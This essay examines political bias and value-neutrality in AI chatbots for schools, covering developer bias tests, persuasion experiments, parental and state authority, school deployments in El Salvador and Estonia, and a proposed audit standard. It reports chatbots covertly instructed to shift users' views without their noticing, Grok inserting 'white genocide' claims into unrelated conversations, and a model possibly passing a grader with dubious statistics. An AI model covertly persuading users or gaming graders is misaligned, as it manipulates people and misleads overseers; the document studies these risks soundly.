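None of the three measures scores truth separately. Anthropic's grader considers accuracy when it compares explanations and advice, but it judges persuasive writing on evidence and persuasiveness. For example, a model might be asked for two essays, one arguing that immigrants commit more crime than people born in the country and one arguing that they don't. If the evidence in that country favours one side, a model that uses only accurate evidence will write a weaker essay for the other, and the pair may fail. The pair may pass if the model supports the weaker case with dubious statistics, unless the grader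 detects them.

OpenAI partly avoids this by exempting factual disagreement and by expecting balance only where several legitimate views exist. Stray hopes that people who care about accuracy will not approve of sloppy answers. Some will not, but people attached to a false claim may also refuse to approve an answer that leaves it out. Stray would even give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, hoping that the arguments for a round one will be more convincing. A teacher might reasonably object to this approach. A school needs a separate check on accuracy, whichever measure of neutrality it uses.

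The developers' tests are also based on American politics. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't assess other countries. OpenAI says early results suggest that its five kinds of bias appear elsewhere too, but that doesn't show that political disputes elsewhere have the same two sides. In Sweden, the Left, Green and Centre parties strongly support a third legal gender, while the Social Democrats oppose it as strongly as the right-wing nationalist Sweden Democrats. A test that paired "left" with "right" would misdescribe the dispute. Sweden's eight parties form 28 possible pairs, so comparing them all across Anthropic's topics and tasks would take 37,800 pairs of prompts instead of 1,350. Few issues have eight distinct positions, so a sensible test could be much smaller, but somebody who knows the country has to design it.

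Crude favoritism is a less serious problem than it sounds when developers grade their own models. Claude as grader scored Gemini and Grok above Claude, and the overall even-handedness scores from Claude and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86. A subtler problem is that a developer chooses the topics, the criteria and the grading model, then trains its next model with the same idea of fairness. Scores near 99% may show real improvement without addressing what the test overlooks, which the Post's results suggest is quite a lot. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so a supplier could run the test on its own product, including the system prompt.

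Peter Greene, a longtime English teacher in Pennsylvania, objects to the idea of balance itself in *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, a Curmudgucation blog post about OpenAI's test that the National Education Policy Center republished without necessarily endorsing it. He writes that he doesn't need "both sides of flat earth theory or holocaust denial". This is a strong objection to equal space on every subject but a weaker one to OpenAI's test, which requires balance only among legitimate views, although someone still has to decide which views are legitimate.

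A model can also offer balance where many schools wouldn't want it. Fisher and colleagues asked models about statements that were based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date, gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Responding this way might not have lowered its score on a paired test.

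Greene also objects that adding a slant to a question changes the question. Someone who asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" and someone who asks why it doesn't send in the army want to know different things, so good answers will differ. OpenAI allows the content to differ but requires both answers to be equally objective, which a grader then has to judge. In OpenAI's test so far, that grader is another OpenAI model. Greene doubts that anyone can settle that question for subjects like the causes of the American Civil War, and asks who will determine whether the company's adjustments have worked.

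## Who may decide which values a classroom tool passes on

Before anyone can judge whether a developer's adjustments have worked, somebody has to decide what the answers should be like. Many parents suspect that nobody with a right to decide this for their children has done so, and some call the result indoctrination. Their argument might go:

1. The tool has stances on open questions.
2. Pupils who use it move towards those stances.
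3. They move without weighing the reasons.
4. Nobody entitled to choose stances for other people's children chose these ones.
5. So a school that supplies the tool is indoctrinating its pupils.

The first premise is true of most models on at least some questions, such as whether AI is good for society, but the other premises are less certain.

### Do conversations with AI change people's minds?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an unusually realistic test. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever a conversation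 offered a natural opening. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

In an earlier side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a rosy picture and others a balanced one.

| What the chatbot did | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | People passed in a line of 100 |
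|---|---|---|
| Dropped hints for eight weeks | 0.034 | About 1 |
| Gave a rosy view of a set topic | 0.168 | About 7 |
| Argued openly in one conversation | 0.36 | About 14 |

For 100 people lined up by their support for something, the last column shows how many others a person in the middle would pass, assuming a bell-shaped spread of opinion.

The hints had little effect partly because there were few chances to make them. Four in ten people in that group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that nudged everyone towards economic topics. But the effect was small even on the people the hints reached. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw at least one argument about basic income by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those additional people was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

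Velez and colleagues find this fairly reassuring about elections, but it's less reassuring about schools. Only 0.3% of conversations on their platform were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion, but a teacher who sets an essay on immigration prompts 30 such conversations in one evening. The social media experiment resembles homework more closely, and about 60% of its effect remained three weeks later. However, the researchers had told that chatbot to slant its answers, so a classroom tool that leans one way by default probably has less effect.

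Smaller studies report bigger shifts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement. The shifts ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations and were larger two weeks later. The sample was small, and because the study compared people with themselves, these figures may not be on the same scale as those in the table. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots among 83 people. Opinions changed in 59% of people whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 33% of those whose chatbot supported them, and 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations can also affect what people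 do, including whether they sign a petition.

None of these experiments tested school pupils. An 11-year-old may have weaker opinions than an adult and more trust in whatever the school provides, which would make the effect larger. But pupils may also copy the answer into a worksheet and soon forget it, which would make the effect smaller. The second premise is well supported for adults in conversations about a set topic, and is a reasonable guess for children.

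### Do people weigh the reasons?

People aren't wronged when a good argument changes their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of randomised survey experiments, found that long conversations packed with information shifted political attitudes most. This suggests that people respond to what look like reasons, although a conversation full of information can still be wrong.

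Participants in the moral judgement study didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This is concerning, but they may still have considered its arguments.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing with an AI assistant that suggested opinionated text. The writers used their own judgement to some extent, since they accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. A pupil writing about immigration with a chatbot could think carefully about each suggestion and still hand in a one-sided essay, because the chatbot never suggested some of the arguments.

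The third premise therefore needs rewording. Pupils may well weigh the reasons they see, but the tool selects those reasons. This is a milder charge than indoctrination, and it applies equally to a textbook. But a teacher or an official can read a whole textbook before any pupil opens it. Nobody can read all of a chatbot's answers in advance, so it matters more who chose the tool and on what terms.

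### Parents, state, teachers, pupils and developers

Amy Gutmann's *Democratic Education* (1987) argues that no one should decide alone which values children are taught. If the state alone decides, as in Plato's ideal republic, it can shape citizens to suit itself. If parents alone decide, some children will never encounter a view their parents dislike. If educators aim only to keep every choice open and stay neutral among ways of life, they can't teach even the virtues that democracy depends on.

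Gutmann therefore divides authority among parents, citizens and professional educators, within two limits. "Nonrepression" forbids anyone from using schools to stop children thinking about rival ideas of a good life and a good society. "Nondiscrimination" forbids excluding any child from an education fit for a citizen. On this view, an elected school board could buy a tool that teaches tolerance, but not one that won't explain the case for lower immigration.

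Defenders of parental authority think this gives other citizens too much power. Stephen Gilles's *On Educating Children* (1996) supports an argument along these lines:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what is good for a child.
2. Somebody has to decide anyway.
3. Parents usually know the child better and care more than officials do.
4. So the state should defer to parents unless their choice is plainly unreasonable.

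William Galston adds that parents have an interest of their own, because people can't fully live by their beliefs if the state prevents them from raising their children in them. These are good arguments about one's own child, but they don't give a parent authority over the other 29 children in the class. The third premise also doesn't show that parents know more about climate science.

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) argues that adults can violate a child's right to make choices later in life by closing off the options now. A five-year-old can't yet choose a religion or a career, so Feinberg compares the right to something held in trust until the child grows up. Claudia Mills objects that no childhood keeps every future open, and that sampling six religions isn't the same as growing up in one. The objection is fair, but a chatbot only has to meet a modest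 version of Feinberg's demand. Pupils should be able to find out what other people believe and why, and get a true account of it.

Older pupils also have a claim to be heard now. A 16-year-old in Austria can vote, and might reasonably want a say in how the school's chatbot discusses the parties. Schools could at least ask pupils. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports that a participant in the student strand of Estonia's national AI programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April about how they used AI and whether they trusted it. The most surprising finding was how much the schools differed. At some, people didn't know how to create an account.

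Teachers have the best claim to decide how the tool works in a lesson, since they know the class and have to deal with whatever the chatbot says. Their unions have begun to negotiate directly with developers. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, hopes the safeguards in that agreement, which covers pupils' data, will one day become law. A similar agreement on how chatbots answer political questions would give teachers more influence than they have now, but parents and voters could object that unions have political views too.

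The developer has the weakest claim to choose these values, although it makes most of the decisions. A company may choose what to sell and refuse uses it considers harmful, so it may turn down a school's request. But that doesn't entitle it to decide what a district's pupils learn about immigration. Some parents trust a product because of who made it. WORLD's *Should elementary students use AI tools?* describes Nate Fischer, an American father whose son uses a maths tutor called Synthesis. Fischer trusts the app because he knows the values of its co-founder, who says he is a Christian. (Fischer's firm was also considering investing in it.) This kind of trust is probably harmless for maths, but a maker's values are a poor guide to how a tool will handle moral questions, since a model can pick up stances that nobody at the company intended, as the experiments with WildChat and Alpaca showed.

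The fourth premise is therefore mostly true of a tool that a school buys off the shelf and leaves on its default settings. It's also the easiest premise to make false. If an elected board, with teachers and parents involved, decides in public how the tool should handle open questions, someone entitled to choose the tool's values has done so. Parents who disagree may still object, but they can find out about the decision and try to reverse it.

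### What *Mahmoud v. Taylor* gives parents

American law has recently strengthened the parents' side. During the 2022–23 school year, Montgomery County in Maryland introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into its elementary schools. At first parents could withdraw their children from those lessons, but the school board ended that option, and a group of Christian and Muslim parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the parents by six to three. It ordered the board to notify these parents before using the books and to let them withdraw their children from the lessons while the case continued.

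Under the Court's test, a public school burdens parents' religious freedom if its teaching poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. The school must then show that its policy serves an interest of the highest importance and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Courts should consider the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that pressures them to conform. In Montgomery County, the children were young and the books celebrated same-sex weddings. The board had also suggested that teachers reply "That comment is hurtful" if a child said someone born a girl can't be a boy.

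A chatbot could easily give the same reply. But a tool looks much safer under this test if it tells a 16-year-old what the law on marriage is and what supporters and opponents say about it. The Court drew a similar line when it noted that one of the books did more than mention same-sex marriage as an existing practice.

The parents' victory protects only religious objections, so it doesn't help an atheist who dislikes a chatbot's answers on immigration. It also lets parents withdraw only their own children, which the Court said would give them "no substantive control over the curriculum itself". Uddin's *When inclusion becomes compulsion* reads the ruling as a way of combining inclusion with choice, not as permission to remove gay and transgender people from lessons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which The Advocate quotes, called it "a parental veto power over curricular choices". Her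 worry seems realistic for chatbots, because a supplier that fears complaints could block the disputed subject for everyone, and objecting parents would then control what other people's children learn.

How the ruling applies to a chatbot depends partly on whether using it is more like a lesson or a visit to the library. MTSU's *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that the parents objected to teachers reading and discussing the books in class, not to the books being on a shelf. A pupil who asks a chatbot about same-sex marriage out of curiosity is doing something like browsing a shelf, although the chatbot, unlike a library book, can tell the pupil that he or she is wrong. It's closer to a lesson if the teacher has told the whole class to use the chatbot for an assignment on families.

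Advance warning is harder still. A school can announce that it will read a storybook on Tuesday, but it can't announce that a pupil will bring up marriage during a history exercise. The school could block some topics for some pupils, or let those pupils do the work without the tool. The board complained that opt-outs had become unworkable, but the Court held that a board can't escape its duty by designing a curriculum that makes them cumbersome. A district that builds one chatbot into every subject might also find opt-outs unworkable.

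### Three ways to build the tool

Whoever decides will have to choose among designs. The tool could give every school the same answers, adjust its answers to each community, or set out the range of reasonable views and let the pupil choose.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree. Slightly simplified, with x for the question, they are:

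- Steerable: told to take perspective a, the model gives an answer to x that faithfully reflects a.
- Distributional: the model gives each answer to x as often as people in a chosen population do.
- Overton: the model's response to x includes every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.)

Suppose 60% of a country thinks abortion should be legal and 40% thinks it shouldn't. If 30 pupils each ask a distributional tool, about 18 will get the first answer and 12 the second. Together, the answers match the country's split, but each pupil hears only one side, picked by chance. That is useful for simulating a poll but a strange way to teach. A steerable tool set up for a Catholic school would give the Catholic answer. An Overton tool would give both answers, along with positions in between, such as that abortion should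 be legal only in early pregnancy.

The community-adjusted design is a form of steerable pluralism, and the range-of-views design is a form of Overton pluralism. A common tool could take any of these forms or none, because "common" describes only who gets the tool. If it's just one model on its default settings, it isn't pluralistic.

The main weakness of a common tool is that one bad decision reaches every pupil at once. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. If every school in a country had been using Grok, they would all have had the problem that day. Supporters of a common tool can reply that everyone would also have noticed. Outsiders can test one tool much more easily than a thousand local versions, and pupils from different communities can argue about an answer they have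 all seen. This is a good reply as long as outsiders are free to test the tool and publish what they find.

One objection to adjusting the tool to each community is that it confines children to the views they were born among. A chatbot makes this easier than a human teacher does, because a supplier could set up a different version for every family. A technical objection is that a tool could pass a religious school's test questions while applying somebody else's principles, and then go wrong on a question nobody had tested. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding still reached similarly accurate results.

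A defender would say that families already choose schools with a point of view, and that a chatbot that constantly contradicts the teachers makes that choice meaningless. I find this a convincing reason to let a school set the chatbot's emphasis and tone and state its own position. It doesn't justify hiding what other people think, which would violate both Gutmann's principle of nonrepression and Feinberg's right to an open future.

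The range-of-views design seems the fairest, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The first test resembles Dearden's epistemic criterion, while the second resembles Bailey's behavioural one and has the same problem with evolution. To avoid false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they noted that models at the time weren't good at this. A school could avoid much of the problem by using this design only for questions it has already classed as open.

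Some religious parents have a deeper objection. They believe that listing their faith as one option among several already contradicts it. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee complained that reading textbooks exposed their children to too many other outlooks. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the school hadn't required the children to believe anything they read. The Supreme Court weakened that reasoning in *Mahmoud* when it said that calling something "exposure" doesn't settle the matter, but it also counted neutral presentation in a school's favour. A better reply to these parents is probably that the tool can describe a faith as its believers do, including their claim that it's the only true one, without endorsing or denying that claim.

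### A religious school, a divided district and a government that wants praise

A Catholic secondary school has a good case for adjusting a classroom tool to reflect its values. Its chatbot could first explain the Church's teaching on abortion and describe it as the school's own view, then give the law, accurate medical facts and a fair account of why others disagree. A pupil who is gay or has stopped believing needs the information beyond the school's view more than most. The school should test the tool closely, because models often represent a group's views less well than their confident answers suggest.

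A district that splits evenly over immigration has no single community view to which a tool could be adjusted. The side that wins the school board by a few votes could rewrite two lines of the system prompt, and the other side could change them back after the next election. The range-of-views design works best in such a district. Stray's test is to ask people on each side whether an answer treats them fairly, which gives the board a standard besides the views of its own majority.

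Neither design is safe under a government that wants praise. If schools share a common tool, the government can reach every pupil with one instruction. It can claim to speak for the community if the tool adjusts to communities, or declare its critics unreasonable if the tool presents reasonable views. It may not have to give an instruction at all, since state-controlled media already affect what models learn.

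In this case the developer's power to refuse becomes valuable, even though it's a poor basis for deciding what pupils should think. But a company that wants a contract for a whole country's schools has a strong reason not to refuse. Outside testing is a better safeguard, but such a government is likely to prevent it before anything else.

### El Salvador and Estonia

Two small countries have already chosen suppliers for their schools. One is El Salvador. In December 2025, xAI announced that it would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils there within two years. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 President Nayib Bukele promised "fantastic news" in reply to a post by xAI's founder, Elon Musk, about Grok in Salvadoran education.

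In September, Bukele said that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had reached the level of Germany and Sweden (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). El Salvador also has a World Bank-supported reform that uses virtual tutors. It has grown from ten schools in 2024 to 1,000 (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*). It isn't clear how much these programmes overlap or which tutors run on Grok, so Grok shouldn't get credit or blame for the pilot schools' scores.

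Test scores don't show what a tutor tells a 15-year-old who asks about El Salvador's state of emergency, under which the authorities have arrested tens of thousands of people since 2022. Many Salvadorans credit the policy with making their streets safe, while human rights groups say that innocent people are in prison. A government's choice of supplier can matter here even if it doesn't request flattering answers. Grok differed from the other models on crime in the Swedish tests, though that doesn't show how it would answer in Spanish about El Salvador. Jouli (2026), in *El Salvador*, objects to private power instead, seeing the country's digital education as subject to the rules of a new financial and technological aristocracy. Both worries can be justified, since the same contract can serve the interests of a government and a company.

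Estonia chose a supplier too, but has been more open about the risks. Its programme, AI Leap, is a partnership between the state and private companies. Nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades got free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes a version, also piloted by the programme, that asks pupils questions. Asking questions resembles the role of Stenhouse's impartial chair and should give a model fewer chances to state an opinion.

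A state can choose a classroom tool, but it can't make people like it or control what teachers use. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI, 182 pupils gave the programme's learning app an average of 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning the share who would warn others off it exceeded the share who would recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. In a spring survey of nearly 800 Estonian teachers, 95% had used AI in their work, mostly ChatGPT, but a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

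The foundation that runs AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme, and the experts identified 12 risks. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with the Estonian state's fundamental values. Another is that an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure. The experts also warn that schools may have too little control over the app to meet their own legal duties. A small country may therefore have to choose between a good tool with somebody else's values and a weaker one of its own. Even its own tool may not reflect local views especially well, as was the case with Jais, the model made for Arabic.

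The warning about value drift uses the state's values as the standard. That is reasonable in Estonia, where those values include free speech and democratic elections. But a government that wants praise could use the same warning, word for word, to demand a friendlier chatbot. Whether the standard is reasonable depends on whether the state's values leave room for criticism of the state, which is roughly what Gutmann's principle of nonrepression requires.

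OpenAI, itself a supplier, advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers can't veto. This is good advice, but for questions about a government's own record, the government would also have to be unable to veto the evaluation.

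## What an acceptable standard for a classroom tool would contain

An independent evaluator needs a written standard to test a tool against. England has a law about politics in schools and a separate set of standards for AI products in schools, but neither specifies how a supplier's chatbot should answer a question about immigration.

### England's law on politics in the classroom

Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires a state school's head teacher, governing body and local authority to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to give pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up at school or in activities the school organises. Academies and independent schools have similar duties.

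Section 407 doesn't depend on who raises the issue, so it probably covers a chatbot used in a lesson. It's less clear whether it covers a pupil using the same chatbot at home. Either way, the duty falls on the school and the local authority, not the supplier. A head who didn't test a tool that turned out to be slanted might struggle to show that the school took reasonable steps.

The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains how to apply these duties. It takes "partisan" to mean one-sided, following a 2007 court judgment. Balance doesn't require equal time, or an opposing view for every view a teacher covers. Where practical, pupils should hear at least two significantly different perspectives, and teachers should correct factual mistakes without steering the class to a single conclusion. The guidance treats climate science as fact and climate policy as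 a political issue. It treats opposition to racism as a shared principle, not a political view, and it leaves faith schools free to teach their faith.

Much of this would suit a chatbot, but the guidance also lets teachers achieve balance over time. A class can spend several lessons on socialism alone if the teacher makes clear that people disagree about it. A chatbot can't rely on later lessons, because a pupil may ask it only one question about immigration.

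### Product standards that leave politics out

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what AI products must do to count as safe for schools in England. They must not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", which include flattery and "absolute, or unjustified confidence". They should avoid phrases such as "I think", and should normally offer hints before full answers. Suppliers should keep records of prompts and responses, test new versions before release, and have a formal complaints process for safety problems.

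The standards don't address political balance, and sections 406 and 407 aren't among the many laws they list. The rule against unjustified confidence should stop a tool from presenting a disputed immigration policy as obviously right. But a tool that leaves out half the arguments can still mislead, even if its tone is modest and it persuades no one.

Read literally, the ban on persuasion might also stop a tool from writing a speech for a classroom debate. Cases like this may be why the department and the University of Oxford asked the public to submit imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or are hard to judge. Oxford's *Call for Submissions* was open from 14 September to 16 October.

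In November, the government gave more details of its plan to certify education technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government will run the scheme itself and may make participation compulsory if too few suppliers join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Certification will focus on safety requirements, so a tool could earn a certificate and still give answers that put the school in breach of section 407. A busy head might reasonably assume that a certified tool also complies with section 407.

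It also matters what the certifiers examine. In written evidence to MPs, the EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education technology platforms, argues that oversight relies too much on suppliers' documents and should rest on independent audits of how systems behave. Such audits seem especially important for political answers, since a supplier can honestly describe its tool as balanced without having tested it in Urdu.

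### Germany, the United States and China

Germany has a well-known, non-statutory standard for political teaching called the Beutelsbach consensus. Hans-Georg Wehling wrote it down from the common ground that he and other educators, who came from rival political camps, found at a 1976 conference in the town of Beutelsbach. Under the consensus, teachers mustn't overwhelm pupils with an opinion and so prevent them from forming their own. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must appear controversial in class. Pupils should also learn to analyse a political situation in light of their own interests and to look for ways to influence it.

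The rule about controversy could apply to a chatbot almost unchanged, but it's ambiguous about questions that scholars have settled but politicians still dispute, such as whether humans are warming the climate. The aim of helping pupils to act is harder for a chatbot to meet, because a list of arguments for and against a bus route doesn't help a pupil who wants to know how to get the council to keep it.

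The United States has a rule on neutral AI, but it covers language models bought by federal agencies, not by schools. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires these models to be truthful when people ask for facts. It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

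The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible, and a Catholic school's tool could meet it by labelling the Church's view as the school's own. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so it takes a side in a political dispute while demanding neutrality. A Democratic president could write an equally one-sided order with different examples.

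The federal education department has given school districts little guidance on buying AI, according to Stateline, though a group of 16 southern states has published a checklist. One of the people who led that work advises districts to have adults test a tool before any student uses it.

China's rules are the most explicit about content. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert the state. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements for testing this. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, with the second set including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A national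 standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

The testing in this standard is quite good, and its limit on unnecessary refusals is worth copying. It also shows that a standard can be precise, measurable and enforceable and still require a chatbot to protect the government from criticism.

### Supplier promises, and a test before purchase

Some suppliers have accepted binding terms. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to ten principles, written by the American Federation of Teachers, that districts can add to their contracts. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft may not train models on student or teacher data or offer companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment, and must report data breaches within 72 hours. A district can end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the terms. About two dozen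 districts have expressed interest, and Anthropic has since adopted the same standards.

On 2 December, Microsoft added a guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. Kelly Clancy, a parent in Brooklyn who campaigns for a moratorium on AI in New York's classrooms, called the new standards "a giant nothingburger". That is harsh on the privacy terms, which a district can enforce, but none of the terms Keierleber describes would help a parent who thinks the chatbot's answer on abortion was one-sided. The terms are mainly useful here as a model, since a contract that lets a district claim damages over a data breach could also let it claim damages if the chatbot fails a test of balance.

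Shauna Knox, a former US Department of Education official, proposed in The Hechinger Report in September that AI tools should have to pass a bias test to be eligible for a district contract. An evaluator would give the tool nearly identical pieces of student work, changing only the name and the signs of the writer's background, and compare the responses. The evaluator would also check which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it covers in full. Districts would repeat the test while students use the tool, because these products change after the sale.

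Knox is mainly concerned with racial bias. One study she cites found that AI assistants for teachers recommended harsher approaches for struggling students whose names read as Black. The same method could easily work for political bias. An evaluator could submit two equally good essays, one for and one against lower immigration, and compare the marks. Most districts already check a product's privacy protections before they buy it, and Knox would add bias testing to that check.

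Almost no district has the staff or technology to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* also warns that many districts can't evaluate suppliers' claims, and recommends that states set purchasing rules and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. A shared test for political balance makes sense for the same reason, so that a village primary school doesn't have to design its own.

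### A candidate standard

The seven clauses below combine the useful parts of these rules with what the experiments show about how answers go wrong. No authority has adopted them as a set. Each has a test, because a clause that nobody can check mostly favors suppliers who confidently claim to meet it.

*1. On a settled question, the tool gives the accepted answer and the kind of evidence behind it, and doesn't present a rejected claim as an equal rival.*

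Pupils often can't tell a good source from a bad one, and a wrong answer about vaccines or drugs could hurt them, so the tool should give the accepted answer to settled questions. It may also explain why some people reject that answer. Subject specialists who don't work for the supplier should write the test questions and answer key. They should include questions with settled answers on subjects that are otherwise open to debate, such as whether abortion causes breast cancer. Some tests should run for several messages with an increasingly doubtful user, since Cheon found that a model's statements about climate science could weaken over a conversation.

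*2. On an open question, the tool states the main rival views in terms that their holders would accept, gives good arguments for each, and endorses none.*

A public school serves families on every side of these issues, and English law already calls for balance on political ones. People who hold each view should judge whether the tool's answers treat that view fairly. Testers can also make matching requests for a one-sided speech for each position, which can show whether the tool helps both sides equally well. Someone also has to check the facts, since both sides may approve of an answer that is inaccurate.

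*3. The tool doesn't volunteer an opinion on an open question. If a pupil asks for one, it explains that it is a computer program and goes back to the arguments.*

When a teacher shares an opinion, the pupils know the teacher and can argue back, whereas a chatbot would share the same opinion with every school that uses it. Banning "I think" isn't enough, because "the fairest policy would be a points system" expresses an opinion without it. An auditor would look for endorsements in answers to neutral questions, and in work that isn't supposed to be political, such as maths problems and feedback on essays. For essays, the auditor could use Knox's method of swapping one feature, and submit two that differ only in whether they oppose or support immigration. If only the one against immigration loses marks for "tone", the tool has expressed an opinion through the mark. Teachers should still be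 able to set up a role-play in which the tool argues a side, as long as the tool labels it as role-play on screen.

*4. The substance of an answer stays the same when the pupil uses loaded words, mentions a political or religious belief, or asks in another language.*

In experiments, models' answers changed with a question's vocabulary, its language and the user's stated politics. A classroom tool may adapt its explanation, since an 11-year-old needs shorter words than a 16-year-old and a Polish speaker may want Polish examples, but it should keep the facts, the range of views and the balance between them the same. An auditor can check this by translating the answers to every version of a question into one language, hiding which version produced each, and comparing them. The versions have to ask the same thing, or a tool will fail for sensibly answering a different question.

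*5. The supplier tells the school which model the tool uses, what instructions it has, which subjects it blocks, which documents it searches and what is known about its training text, and gives notice before changing any of these.*

An audit is worth little if the supplier can change the instructions afterwards without telling anyone. If a supplier treats its instructions as a trade secret, it could show them to the school and the auditor in confidence. Suppliers that don't know what is in the training text should have to say so. The auditor can check the rest of the disclosure by running the declared model with the declared instructions and documents and comparing its answers with the product's. If they differ more than two runs of the product differ from each other, something is missing from the disclosure.

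*6. Teachers can choose sources, switch off subjects and set up one-sided exercises, but nobody at the school can make the tool deny settled facts, hide that rival views exist or demean a group of pupils.*

Teachers can instruct the tool because they know the class and the lesson plan. Limits on those instructions protect pupils from an eccentric teacher or a school board with a small majority, while still letting a faith school present its view as its own. To test the tool, an auditor logs in as a teacher and tries 20 legitimate instructions and 20 forbidden ones. The auditor scores both sets because a tool that refused everything would pass on the forbidden ones.

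*7. Pupils, parents and teachers can send a disputed answer to a named person at the school, who replies by a fixed date. The supplier investigates and publishes how many complaints it received and what it changed.*

An acceptable standard would extend the complaints process that the Department for Education already expects for safety problems to cover accuracy and balance. The school needs the original record, because asking the question again may not reproduce the fault. If a tool gives a bad answer one time in 50, ten more attempts have only an 18% chance of producing another. But records of what children ask about religion or politics are sensitive, so the school should limit who can read them and delete them after a fairly short time. An auditor can test the process by submitting a few answers with known faults and checking the response.

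### An audit with 6,000 answers

Suppose an auditor writes 60 questions, 20 settled and 40 open. Each has five wordings: one neutral, one in each side's vocabulary, one in which the pupil mentions a belief, and one that asks for help with an essay. Because answers vary by chance, the auditor asks the tool each version ten times in English and ten times in the school's second most common language.

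60 questions × 5 wordings × 2 languages × 10 samples = 6,000 answers

A computer can collect these answers in an afternoon. A person reading one a minute would need 100 hours, so another model would probably sort them first, with people checking a sample. If that model wrongly flagged 2% of good answers, it would raise about 120 false alarms, so people should also read every answer it flags.

Ten samples are enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. If one wording in one language produces a slanted answer 26% of the time, ten samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it does so 5% of the time, the chance is 40%.

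The small number of questions is a bigger weakness. Even if the tool gets all 20 settled questions right every time, it could still get as many as 14% of similar questions wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. Asking the same 20 questions more often won't reduce that figure. The auditor could instead use 300 questions with two samples of each version, which also makes 6,000 answers. If 100 of the questions were settled ones and the tool got them all right, the 14% would fall to about 3%. Writing 300 good questions is more work, but it's probably a better use of the same budget. The supplier shouldn't see the questions beforehand, and the auditor should replace some of them each year.

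Fairness on open questions requires people. Say 100 people who want lower immigration and 100 who don't each read one answer, and 55% of each group call it fair. The gap between the groups appears to be zero. But each group is only a sample, and the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.138

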